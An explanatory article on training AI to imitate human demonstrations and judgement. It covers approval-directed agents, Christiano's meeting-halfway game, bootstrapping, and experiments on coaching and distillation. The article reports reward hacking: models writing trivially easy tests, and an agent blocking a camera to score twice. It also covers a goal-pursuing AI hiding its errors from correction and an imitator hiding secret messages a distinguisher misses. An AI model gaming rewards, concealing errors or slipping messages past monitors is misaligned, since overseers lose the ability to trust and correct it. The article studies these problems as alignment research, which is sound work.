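# Training AI to imitate human judgement on tasks people cannot demonstrate: bootstrapping, meeting halfway and iterated amplification

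## Why copying people is attractive and where it stops working

Many machine learning systems learn from people. A person does a task, or picks the better of two attempts at it, and training adjusts the system until its output fits. This works as long as somebody can do the task or recognise a good result. Since at least 2014, researchers worried about more capable systems have asked how to train them when nobody can do either. Several of their proposals, including bootstrapping, meeting halfway and iterated amplification, still rely on human input but try to extend it to these harder tasks. They build on two ordinary training methods.

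### Demonstration and judgement

Imitation learning means training a system to produce what a demonstrator would produce in the same situation. In voice transcription, for example, people listen to recordings and type the words, and the system learns from many recordings and transcripts to type what a person would have typed. Paul Christiano (2016), in *How common is imitation?*, argued that this is a dominant way of training machines, even if the field rarely describes it that way. Translation systems copy translators, and object recognition systems copy the people who label the pictures. Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and most of the schemes in this area go back to his essays.

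The simplest version, behavioural cloning, turns imitation into prediction. In the notation of *LM-GRASP* (2026), a paper on putting jobs in a good order, training minimises

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(a | s) ]

Here s is a situation from the demonstrations, a is the action the expert took in it, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability that the learner, with parameters θ, gives to that action. The loss falls as the learner puts more probability on the expert's action, whether or not that action was a good one.

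Judgement is the other kind of human signal. The person rates attempts or chooses between them, and need not be able to make one. Chat assistants learn partly in this way, from people who read two candidate replies and pick the better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, worked out a practical method on simulated robots and Atari games. A person watches two clips of the learner's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which looks better. A second model, the reward predictor, assigns a number to each moment of behaviour, and training fits those numbers to the person's choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted totals for two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

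exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Equal totals give one half, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Reinforcement learning then trains the learner, by trial and error, to earn a higher reward from the predictor. Since human feedback is expensive, the predictor does most of the rating. *Reward engineering* proposes the same idea, using predicted judgements in place of real ones, as a simple way to save on feedback. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of the learner's interactions with its environment.

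The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without a demonstration, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. *Preference Transformer* (2023) later reported double backflips from 300 comparisons. Human judgement can therefore be used to teach behaviour that nobody has demonstrated, at least where people know the right behaviour when they see it.

### Approving actions instead of pursuing outcomes

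A designer could also give a system an outcome to achieve and let it choose its actions. In his writing from 2014 onwards, Christiano looked for an alternative because he worried that if artificial agents pursue their own objectives and are as clever as people, their goals may shape the future as much as ours do.

*Approval directed agents* proposes an alternative in which an AI system, Arthur, learns from a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur does not plan towards a goal of its own, so any foresight in its behaviour has to come through Hugh's ratings. Christiano later grouped this agent with systems that copy what the user would do and systems that serve the user's short-term preferences, and called them all act-based agents.

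How Hugh rates actions matters more than one might expect. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. Hugh should instead give a very bad rating to driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty to needless caution.

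Most of the case for act-based agents concerns what happens when something goes wrong. A system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, because its users would correct it. Now suppose that Hugh is apathetic and rates superficially. Arthur does lackadaisical work, and somebody notices. Goals can also lock in a designer's early mistakes, whereas an approval-directed agent in an unforeseen situation does whatever its overseer would then approve of, and that can include repairing its own design. Copying has a plainer appeal still. According to *Against mimicry*, a system that predicts what its user would do and does that "never does anything you wouldn't do", so it will not hatch a scheme to take over the world unless its user would. (This holds for an exact copy. How much of it survives in an inexact one is a matter of dispute.)

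Christiano saw a weakness in the argument about graceful failure. Hugh will rate some bad actions highly because he does not understand them, and an agent that searches hard for high ratings may find those actions. Christiano proposed that Hugh's approval also govern the steps of Arthur's reasoning, so that Arthur would have no approved reason to look for Hugh's errors. In 2014 he hoped this would work but had no method for doing it.

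Other researchers objected that goals are easier to learn than good decisions, because a goal is often the shortest description of a way of behaving and there is far more data on cause and effect than on approval. Christiano replies in *Learn policies or goals?* with the example of someone trying to earn the approval of alien overseers. That person could watch the aliens, infer what they value from their behaviour (inverse reinforcement learning), and act on the result. An approval-directed agent can do the same, and can drop the inferred goal wherever its overseer would object to the consequences. The reply seems right, though it assumes a learner already capable of that kind of inference.

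Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a descendant of the proposal at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, and named Christiano's 2014 essay as an earlier statement of a similar target. Their method trains an agent on the reward for its current step plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step helps later on. It never credits earlier steps with rewards from later ones. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that was graded on those test cases. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. When trained with the short-sighted method on the same rewards, it scored lower on the measured reward but higher on good tests that the researchers had held back. This protection against cheating depends on keeping real outcomes out of the overseer's estimate. When the researchers calculated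 that estimate by letting a frozen model play the task to its end, the cheating came back.

In a second environment, a small grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score twice. Using the original project's released data, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* a cheating rate of 91.5% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.0% for MONA with perfect approval. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with a learned approximation. The best such run never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath attributes this to too little training, which is plausible because those runs used at most 3,072 training steps and the original used about a million. It is still unclear how well a realistic overseer would do.

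### Where the human signal runs out

*Approval directed agents* states that the quality of Arthur's decisions cannot exceed the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's. This limit seems just as firm for imitation, since a perfect copy of Hugh is no better than Hugh. But approval-direction and imitation reach the limit in different ways and need different remedies.

Sometimes a person cannot demonstrate the task. For example, nobody can steer a robot with dozens of joints and an inhuman shape through a complicated movement by hand. Judging attempts was enough for the backflip. Bootstrapping, the more general solution, repeatedly uses the current system to help the overseer train a more capable successor. *Against mimicry* gives an example in which a person works with an AI system that handles basic motions, and the record of their joint work is used to train another system to combine those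 motions to perform a complex task. Together, the person and the AI system may be able to demonstrate far more than the person could alone.

In other cases the person cannot judge the result. In the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move, number 37, that looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. Hugh, rating moves one by one, would have given it a low rating, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that their method would probably never find it. In Go, missing such a move would only be a disadvantage, because the rules determine who won. When the reward is imperfect, a strategy people don't understand may be a discovery or may exploit a mistake in the reward, and people can't be relied on to tell which.

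An overseer can fail to judge a learner's work correctly even when it is smarter than the learner. Suppose the overseer asks for an original picture and the learner alters an existing one. The learner needs only one source picture. But because the overseer doesn't know how the learner made the picture, it might have to compare the result with every existing picture to detect the copying. Taylor et al. (2016), a research agenda with eight topics, therefore lists "informed oversight" as a separate problem from "robust human imitation".

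Christiano proposes to deal with weak judgement by strengthening Hugh's. Arthur mostly predicts ratings that Hugh never gives, so it can predict how Hugh would rate a choice after hours of thought, even when Arthur makes that choice in a second. Hugh can also rate small steps, such as where a chess program should search next, instead of its final move. And he can have assistants, including an earlier version of Arthur, which is bootstrapping again, applied to judging instead of doing. Iterated amplification turns this into a training procedure. It alternates between combining a person with several copies of the learner into a slower but more capable system and training a fast model to reproduce that system's output. *Learn policies or goals?* states the condition for optimism, that the person and the AI together are smart enough to evaluate the AI's actions. Experiments are needed to find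 out whether a real team meets that condition.

The remaining, less obvious failure occurs when the person does the task well and can tell good work from bad, but the machine cannot reproduce the way the person works. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives an example from a video game. Eva, a model called a distinguisher, is trained to tell Arthur's play from Hugh's, and Arthur is trained to make its play indistinguishable from Hugh's. Suppose Hugh sometimes collects a star and Arthur cannot learn to. Eva may learn to classify any player who collects a star as human. Arthur then spends its training trying to collect stars, and may finish with very few points although it could have scored as high as Hugh by playing differently.

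This can happen even when Arthur is not the weaker player. A machine can do a task by any method that works, but to copy a person it must reproduce that person's method, including any parts that are hard for a machine. Eva needs only one reliable difference to tell the two apart. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at long division, but it could not write out a schoolchild's working. Being stronger overall does not help if the one missing ability is something the person habitually uses. Copying more faithfully can also make performance worse. For example, a robot too slow to stack blocks at human speed may match its teacher best by imitating the teacher's occasional failures.

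Uneven abilities are also a problem for the obvious fallback of using approval whenever copying fails. According to *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, approval suits weak reasoners that are unlikely to fool the user, and copying suits powerful ones that can imitate a person. A realistic system may be persuasive enough to manipulate Hugh but still unable to imitate him. For such a system, Christiano proposes meeting halfway, in which the human does the task successfully but in a way chosen to be easy for the learner to imitate. In the video game, for example, Hugh stops collecting stars. The resulting performance may be much worse than what either could achieve alone, so Christiano expected to need bootstrapping as well.

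### Language models begin as imitators

These essays were written before it was clear what sort of learner would exist. In *Approval directed agents*, the hard case is a learner that sees only labelled examples of Hugh's approval. The easy case is a system that can assign a probability to any sentence of natural language, so one could ask it how Hugh would rate an action if he had a few hours to think. Large language models have turned out much closer to the easy case because they are trained by imitation.

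The first and largest stage of training a language model, pre-training, aims to make it "output human-like text", according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026). The model reads a text and predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the loss as the average of −log π_θ(xᵢ | x₍<ᵢ₎). This is the behavioural cloning loss, where the situation is the text so far and the expert's action is the writer's next token. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) describes the target as the share of times that a string in the training data continues with a given token. If a phrase occurs 1,000 times and "the" follows it 300 times, the model should give "the" a probability of 0.3.

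A 2026 system has therefore copied an enormous amount of human writing before any overseer rates its behaviour. This greatly weakens the old complaint that approval data are scarce, because a model that has read so much about what people want and praise needs fewer examples of what Hugh in particular would say. Researchers disagree about how much the later stages of training add. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* cites evidence that they mostly raise the chance of a useful answer on the first try. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* cites studies in which reinforcement learning generalises more deeply than further imitation.

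Pre-training also differs from copying Hugh because the model learns from millions of writers, good and bad, and usually sees their finished text without the work behind it. On written tasks, a current model can often imitate a person's style well enough that the star problem looks mild, but methods that people seldom write down remain hard to copy. The corpus also contains few worked examples of tasks that nobody can do and few sound judgements of results that nobody can judge, so training on more text does little to fix either of those failures.

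## The meeting-halfway game

### A robot that copies best by failing

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano imagines a robot learning to stack blocks from a record of a person's trials. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds, whereas it can fail almost exactly as the person does.

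Christiano claims that by many natural measures the best imitation of this person is a robot that fails every time. If the robot's failures are treated as identical to the person's, each trial ends in a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person's probabilities for these are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. The robot never manages a fast stack, so it can vary only how often it fails.

The table below compares three robots. "Match" is the chance that robot and person do the same thing in a given trial. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it is 0 for identical behaviour and 1 when the two never do the same thing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from robot to human is

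D(R‖H) = Σ R(x) ln( R(x) / H(x) )

where R(x) and H(x) are the robot's and the human's probabilities of outcome x. It is infinite if the robot ever does something that the person never does.

| Robot's behaviour | Match | Total variation | KL, robot to human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stacks slowly | 0% | 1 | infinite |
| Stacks slowly, but fails 5% of the time | 0.25% | 0.95 | infinite |
| Always fails | 5% | 0.95 | ln 20, about 3.0 |

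On two measures, a robot that always fails scores better than one that usually stacks the blocks, and the two tie on total variation. The tie slightly weakens Christiano's claim, but total variation still doesn't favor the robot that usually succeeds.

In the other direction, from human to robot, the divergence D(H‖R) is infinite whatever the robot does, because the person usually does something that the robot never does. Behavioural cloning minimises D(H‖R), but it probably doesn't avoid the problem, since a real learner rarely gives any outcome a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the robot's chance of a fast stack is stuck at one in a million and it fails with probability f. The cloning loss is then about 13.1 − 0.05 ln f, which is still lowest when the robot fails as often as it can.

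The user would like a slow, successful stack, but the person never demonstrates one. Christiano's first suggestion is to fall back on maximisation. The robot could infer the person's goal and pursue it, or seek a high score from someone who rates how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He thought this was sensible and the only response anyone really understood at the time, but he wanted to avoid the dangers of a system that searches hard for high scores.

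*Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) suggests another possibility, which is to score an imitator more heavily on the aspects of behaviour that matter. If people answer a question with a number, the imitator could match the mean and variance of their answers and ignore everything else. With the blocks, one could check whether the pile stands and ignore how long it took to build. But somebody has to decide in advance what matters, and a robot scored only on the final pile would not be penalised for damaging the table. The article leaves open how safe such a system would be where its behaviour differs from a human's.

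In meeting halfway, the robot must still imitate the person closely, but the person changes what they do. If they spend 10 seconds on the blocks, the robot can copy what the person does.

### The players and what they want

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this idea into a game for Hugh, Arthur and Eva. They play it over some task, such as writing an explanatory document of a given quality. Nobody needs a formal test of success, but Eva must be able to learn the difference between success and failure. A round has three steps:

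1. Hugh and Arthur each attempt the task.
2. Eva sees both results and guesses which is Hugh's.
3. If Eva is right, she receives +1 and Arthur −1. If she is wrong, she receives −1 and Arthur +1.

Hugh must always complete the task, but he tries to do it in a way that makes Eva mistake his work for Arthur's. Arthur knows nothing about the task and only tries to make Eva mistake his work for Hugh's. The game does not directly reward any player for doing the task well. Arthur learns to do it only because Hugh never fails and Eva would notice if Arthur failed.

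The payoffs alone do not correct the robot's behaviour. Suppose Hugh stacks as he did before, and his pile occasionally collapses. Eva recognises a fast stack as Hugh's and a slow one as Arthur's, so she has to guess only when both piles collapse. If Arthur fails with probability f, his expected payoff is −1 + 0.05f. He does best by failing every time, though he still loses 0.95 points a round on average.

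Suppose Hugh notices Eva's rule and slows down. He also leaves his collapsed piles out of the record. Eva can now identify Arthur by his collapses, but not by a slow, successful stack. Once Arthur learns to stack slowly, Eva can do no better than guess at random, and everyone's expected payoff is zero, unless she finds another difference, such as the path of Hugh's hand or the way he grips a block. Hugh then has to change that too.

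Christiano assumes that play eventually settles because at least one player can no longer improve. Eva may be unable to tell Hugh's work from Arthur's, in which case the training has worked. Otherwise, Hugh cannot succeed in a way that looks like Arthur's, and Arthur cannot make his work look like Hugh's.

### The intersection of human and machine

Christiano says the game can teach Arthur whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. This is roughly what both of them can do, but it excludes tasks they can only do in recognizably different ways. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, both can cross a room, but their intersection cannot move at all, because Eva can always tell them apart.

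The exact definition uses a partition, a division of all the ways of achieving a task X into two sets, H ("human") and A ("machine"). The intersection can achieve X if Eva *cannot* learn a partition with both of these properties:

- Hugh cannot learn to achieve X by any method in A.
- Arthur cannot learn to achieve X by any method in H.

In the room, walking goes into H and crawling into A, and both properties hold. With the blocks, Eva might try putting fast stacks into H and slow ones into A. This partition fails because Hugh can learn to stack slowly.

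The definition makes more sense, though it seems contrived at first, when we consider what must be true if training fails, meaning that play has settled and Arthur still does not achieve X.

1. Hugh achieves X, because the rules require it.
2. Eva can tell success from failure, so she can tell Hugh from Arthur.
3. Her way of telling them apart also sorts the successful methods. Those she would attribute to Hugh form H, and those she would attribute to Arthur form A.
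4. Arthur has had every incentive to find a method in H. If he could learn one, he would use it to fool Eva, and play would not have settled.
5. Hugh has had every incentive to find a method in A. If he could learn one, he would use it, and again play would not have settled.

Failure therefore implies a partition of the kind that the definition rules out, so the training succeeds if Eva cannot learn such a partition. Conversely, if Eva can learn one, the training fails. She can keep using the partition because all of Hugh's successes lie in H, which Arthur cannot reach. Arthur might still be able to do the task in his own way, but the game would not lead him to it.

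The argument is sound, but it relies heavily on the assumptions that Eva can recognise success and that the players search well enough to find anything they can learn. Real training often stops at a poor solution when a better one exists, and in those cases the failure is not evidence about the intersection.

The result also depends on how perceptive Eva is. If she could see only whether somebody had reached the far side of the room, she would accept walking and crawling alike. A more perceptive Eva would notice more differences, which would make the intersection smaller. Christiano argues that the scheme is in one sense the best one could hope for, because if Arthur cannot learn a task this way, it seems natural to say that he cannot do it in a human-like way. Whether it is the best depends on how closely one wants Arthur to resemble a human. If Eva could always identify Arthur by the angle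 of his gripper, he could not learn to stack blocks, even though few users would care about the angle.

### Where the game comes from

The game elaborates two existing methods. One is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow, Bengio and others had proposed shortly before Christiano wrote. A generator produces samples, such as pictures, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Each improves by competing with the other. Arthur corresponds to the generator, Eva to the discriminator and Hugh to the source of real data. Unlike the real data in a GAN, which is fixed, Hugh can adapt to what Arthur is able to do. Christiano expects this to matter where producing something is much harder than recognising it.

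The other ancestor is older. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to teach a program to drive from demonstrations. They could drive competently themselves, but they doubted that they could write down a reward for driving well. They therefore assumed that the expert's unknown reward in any situation s is a weighted sum of known features, such as the lane and the distance to the nearest car:

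R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) lists the features and w their weights. For any way of behaving π, let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature over time, with later moments counting for less. The expected total reward is then w · μ(π). So if the learner's feature totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, their rewards differ by at most ε for any true weights whose absolute values sum to no more than 1. The learner can therefore do about as well as the expert without learning the true weights.

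The algorithm brings the totals together in a loop:

1. Start with some random behaviour and measure its feature totals.
2. Find the weights for which the expert beats every behaviour found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for those weights, add it to the list, and return to step 2.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* matches the roles in the two schemes. Hugh is the expert. Eva carries out step 2, because the weights act as a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from everything the learner has tried. Arthur carries out step 4 by looking for behaviour that this classifier would accept as the expert's.

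Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after on the order of k/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(k/((1−γ)ε)) rounds, where k is the number of features and γ, a number below 1, sets how quickly later moments lose weight. In a simulated grid of 128 by 128 cells, their method needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance than a program that repeated the expert's action wherever it had seen one and otherwise moved at random. They also demonstrated five driving styles in a simulator for two minutes each, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible. The program learned a recognisable version of every style. When it imitated the aggressive style, it was in collision about 13% of the time, compared with 12% for the demonstrator. But it spent 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with the demonstrator's 47%, so Eva could have told them apart if she watched closely enough.

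Christiano writes that this framework will never perform better than the expert, while Abbeel and Ng promise performance "comparable to or better than" the expert's. The two claims fit different ways of using the list of behaviours that the algorithm returns. If one mixes the behaviours so that the feature totals match the expert's, the reward is at most ε above or below the expert's, and Christiano is essentially right. If a person instead inspects the list and picks a favourite, as Abbeel and Ng did in the driving test, the chosen behaviour may be better than the expert's, but the improvement comes from the person's choice.

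### Hugh's extra move

Abbeel and Ng assume that their learner can find the best behaviour for any weights. This assumption fails in the video game with the star, because Arthur cannot learn to collect stars however heavily Eva weights them.

Christiano adds a step in which Hugh looks at what Eva has learned. If her classifier is a weighted sum, he may be able to read the weights directly. Otherwise, he can play the game for a while and observe what makes her guess "human". He then tries to score as highly as he can without prompting that guess, which here means leaving the stars alone. Eva trains again, and if she finds another difference, Hugh adjusts again.

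Most differences are more complicated than a star. Arthur may move through the game along paths that a person would not naturally take and may find hard to imitate. Christiano suggests that Hugh could steer an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", so that Hugh chooses the strategy and the AI handles the movement. Alternatively, a program could start from Hugh's path and search for a nearby one that fools Eva. Both suggestions give Hugh AI help, so meeting halfway is not clearly separate from bootstrapping.

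Eva must also train on Arthur's past strategies, not only his current one. Suppose Hugh reaches for a block from the left half the time and from the right half the time, and Arthur currently always reaches from the left. If Eva trains only on Arthur's current behaviour, she learns to associate the left with Arthur. Arthur then switches to the right, and she learns the opposite rule. This can repeat forever, with Eva losing every time. If she trains against all of Arthur's past strategies, she sees that he has used both sides, and she stops using the side to tell him from Hugh. This is why Abbeel and Ng compare the expert with every behaviour found so far. Christiano mentions multiplicative weights, a general technique with strong guarantees, which he describes as amounting to giving all past strategies equal weight and adding a reward for being unpredictable.

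In a game between two sides with opposed interests, which side commits first also makes no essential difference, as long as both can randomise. Eva can therefore choose her classifier before Hugh gives his demonstration, if she is clever enough to anticipate how he will approach the task. This makes Hugh's job easier, because he only has to fool one classifier, which he can examine. With capable enough players, the repeated rounds might not be needed, because Arthur would see in advance where the game was heading and choose a human-like method that he could carry out.

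Researchers already do something similar without the game, since they tend to choose tasks that current systems can manage and to demonstrate them in ways those systems can copy. Christiano was unsure whether making the process explicit would have practical benefits. He mainly wanted to be able to ask how it would scale as learners become more capable and human time more expensive.

### Consulting the person occasionally

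Playing a full round for every decision would take Hugh more time than doing all the work himself. The solution is to play very few rounds. *Human in counterfactual loop*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a system that tosses a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin comes up heads, with a probability of, say, 0.001%, or once in 100,000 decisions, the system consults a person. Whether or not it comes up heads, the system acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. This lets one person oversee many machines.

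Asking people for the answer some of the time is useful, even though always predicting it might seem simpler. People who are never consulted may forget what they are supposed to be doing, and most predictors need some real answers to learn from. Asking also turns a vague hypothetical question into an experiment that sometimes takes place.

Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why cases should be chosen at random after the learner has acted. If the learner cannot predict which decisions will become training data, it cannot treat them differently, so good behaviour on the checked cases should carry over to the others. The guarantee is weaker for rare disasters. If Hugh is consulted once per 100,000 decisions, an error that occurs once in a million decisions would be checked about once in a hundred billion decisions, after roughly 100,000 such errors had gone through.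 Perhaps for this reason, *Mimicry and meeting halfway* also allows a separate, adversarial system to call Hugh in when it suspects a mistake.

In Christiano's version, Arthur proposes an action x, and the system usually carries it out. Occasionally it pauses before x happens and consults Hugh. Hugh takes time to understand the situation without seeing x, and he can ask Eva, who has not seen x either, how she will judge. He then produces his own action, x′, which must be something he wants done and must look like Arthur's work. Eva receives both actions and guesses which is Arthur's, and the payoffs follow as before. Arthur chooses every action as if Hugh were about to be consulted.

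### What the game demands of its players

The proof works only if Eva can recognise success. That is easy in the Sudoku example from Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, where people always solve the puzzle and a distinguisher can check a finished grid even if the imitator cannot fill one in. For a research paper or a medical plan, telling success from failure may take as much expertise as the work itself. If Eva lacks that expertise, Arthur can fool her with work that only looks successful. The game therefore does not help with tasks whose results nobody can judge.

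Eva can also overlook differences that matter. In another example from the same article, people produce photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs with secret messages hidden inside them. The distinguisher cannot find the messages, so training does not remove them. The article compares this with a method in which the imitator states a probability distribution over answers and is scored by the probability it gave to the human's actual answer. That method avoids the hidden-message problem but makes it harder to tell when the imitator is doing badly in absolute terms. Language models learn from this kind of score, which also rewards a robot for failing in the block example.

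The hidden messages matter for Christiano's case for safety. He argues that a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely in this scheme, because no player is trying to bring about anything in the outside world. Hugh would very rarely do anything catastrophic, so an Eva who can recognise catastrophe would attribute it to Arthur, and the operators could block any action she attributes to him. This is an advantage over a system that pursues a goal. But Arthur's training rewards him for getting past Eva, so she is least reliable as a safeguard against the actions she has trouble recognising. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects several arguments that an advanced imitator of humans would threaten humanity with extinction, but its defence concerns supervised learning and does not automatically extend to a learner that earns its reward by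 fooling a judge.

Eva and Arthur must also stay at roughly the same level. Christiano took this from early experience with GANs, and it fits the payoffs. If Eva is far ahead, Arthur receives −1 for nearly everything and cannot tell a slightly better attempt from a worse one. If she is far behind, he wins with poor imitations and has no reason to improve. This constraint is awkward because the proof requires Eva to be strong enough to recognise success from the start.

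Hugh has to understand Eva well enough to see what he should change. Christiano suggests that Hugh could learn by trial and error from detailed feedback, that the classifier could be transparent, or that Eva could learn to explain her judgements. In a video game with a dozen features, reading the classifier's weights may be enough. But a large neural network may rely on thousands of slight cues, and even with a good explanation, Hugh would still have to alter them all at once. In text, for example, a writer trying to pass for a language model might have to control the frequency of hundreds of ordinary words while also getting the argument right.

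Even if the players meet all these demands, the intersection can only do tasks that both parties can do, and it may fail at tasks that both do well. Christiano hoped bootstrapping would make up for this loss, but he was less confident that it would work here than for approval-directed agents. Later experiments in simpler settings tested how much a learner gains when its teacher adapts and how much performance the teacher gives up.

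## Experiments in fitting the teaching to the learner

Nobody seems to have published a test of the whole meeting-halfway game with a person playing Hugh, though one may exist under another name. The nearest experiments each cover only part of the game. In most of them, the teacher is a program or a fixed collection of text. Two robotics groups asked people to change their demonstrations, but those people only needed to make small changes to a familiar motion.

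### A coach that asks for less

In *Imitation Learning by Coaching*, He, Daumé and Eisner (2012) studied learners that cannot reproduce an expert's best actions, either because they are too simple or because the expert has information they lack. They replaced the expert with a coach that shows actions nearly as good but easier to learn.

Their method extends DAgger, which trains in rounds. In each round, the learner acts, the expert labels each situation the learner reaches with the best action, and the learner trains on all the labels so far. A learner that only copies recorded demonstrations may make one mistake and land in a situation the expert never showed, so its extra loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. DAgger's extra loss grows only in proportion to the number of steps if a single mistake adds a limited amount of loss. Both guarantees also depend on the learner's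 error in imitating the expert, so they are weak when that error stays high.

In situation s, the coach shows the action a that maximises

λ · score(s, a) − L(s, a)

Here L(s, a) is the loss from the action, score(s, a) measures how strongly the learner currently favours it, and λ sets how much weight the coach gives to that preference. Suppose the best action has a loss of 0 and a score of 0.1, and another has a loss of 0.2 and a score of 0.6. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.1 and 0.4, so the coach shows the second action. With λ = 0.3, they are 0.03 and −0.02, so the coach shows the best one. He and colleagues began with the expert's actions, set λ to 1 in the second round, and divided it by e (about 2.7) in each later round.

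They tested this on radar signals, digits and image segments. The learner had to choose which measurements to take before a classifier made its decision. The expert program knew the correct class in advance and picked measurements that favoured it. The learner could hardly copy these choices, because at the start it had little information to tell the cases apart. On the digits, DAgger improved sharply in the second round, while the coached learner improved more gradually but reached a higher reward. Coaching also did better than DAgger in almost every setting across the three datasets. It still fell far short of the expert, which He and colleagues attribute to the limited range of policies available to the learner. Missing information probably explains some of the gap too, since the learner did not know the correct class in advance.

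So a less demanding teacher can be a better one, at least for a while. But as λ shrinks, the coach returns to the expert's actions, and the advantage the paper proves for coaching should fade over a long run. Returning to the expert makes sense for a skill the learner has not acquired *yet*, but in the video game from the previous section, the coach would go back to demonstrating how to collect stars that Arthur can never collect. The coach may also show an action that does the task worse, which the rules forbid Hugh from doing.

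### Demonstrations beyond the student's reach

Language models make it possible to give the same demonstrations to students of very different ability. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models on worked solutions to 7,500 maths problems and averaged each model's scores on five maths tests. In one comparison, two teachers of the same size wrote either long solutions, with reflection and second thoughts, or short ones. In the other, a teacher with 72 billion parameters competed with one that had 3 billion. These are the scores of the six students from the Qwen2.5 family:

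| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students of up to 3 billion parameters learned better from short solutions, and those of 7 billion or more learned better from long ones. Four students from the Llama family followed the same pattern. The evidence that small students need small teachers is weaker and comes mostly from the very smallest models. One of the five tests appears to have only 30 questions, so a single answer on it changes the average by about 0.7 points, and the differences for the 1.5-billion and 3-billion students are hardly larger than that.

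Difficult demonstrations still helped when they made up a small share of the training data. The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when one fifth of the training solutions were long and the rest short, compared with 43.4 when all were short. It scored 45.8 when one fifth of the solutions came from the large teacher and the rest from the small one.

The small students seem to have struggled partly because they were copying an unfamiliar way of talking. The words whose ranking changed most after training were largely matters of style, such as "wait" and "But". But a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in maths had a smaller gap than the general model of that size, and Li and colleagues suspect that the general model lacked the necessary knowledge. A teacher can fix unfamiliar style by changing the wording, but missing knowledge may require a different solution or more teaching beforehand.

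### Rewriting the expert's text

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change the wording automatically. In *Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), the model first attempts each problem, and its correct solutions become training data. When a solution is wrong, the model tries again with guidance. The method uses the expert's own solution only if that attempt also fails. On five maths benchmarks, this beat both ordinary fine-tuning on expert solutions and a more recent variant.

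*Patch the Distribution Mismatch* (2026) trains a model to do the rewriting, where earlier methods used a fixed instruction. The student learns from a rewritten answer only if it passes a check against the task and the expert's answer; otherwise it learns from the original. In *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026), teacher and student write the demonstration together. The teacher supplies the stretches of text that carry the ability, the student supplies those that are only style, and trained predictors determine where each stretch ends. The method is meant for students that have already learned their own style of reasoning, since a model without one usually picks up the teacher's style easily and without harm.

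A gentler approach keeps the expert's words but allows for other acceptable ones. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model as teacher and student, but only the teacher sees the expert's answer in its prompt. At each token of that answer, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so reasonable alternatives keep some of their probability. Qwen and Llama models trained this way were more accurate on the new task than after ordinary fine-tuning, and they usually lost less of their general ability.

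These results support the view that students learn more easily from demonstrations that resemble what they would produce anyway. Most of the methods change how a solution reads. The one in *Mind the Gap* comes closer to meeting halfway because it accepts any correct solution that the student finds. But the student learns little from problems it can already solve, and the method falls back on the expert for those where the student most needs help. It also requires a way to tell which solutions are correct, much as Eva must be able to recognise success.

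### Training against a distinguisher

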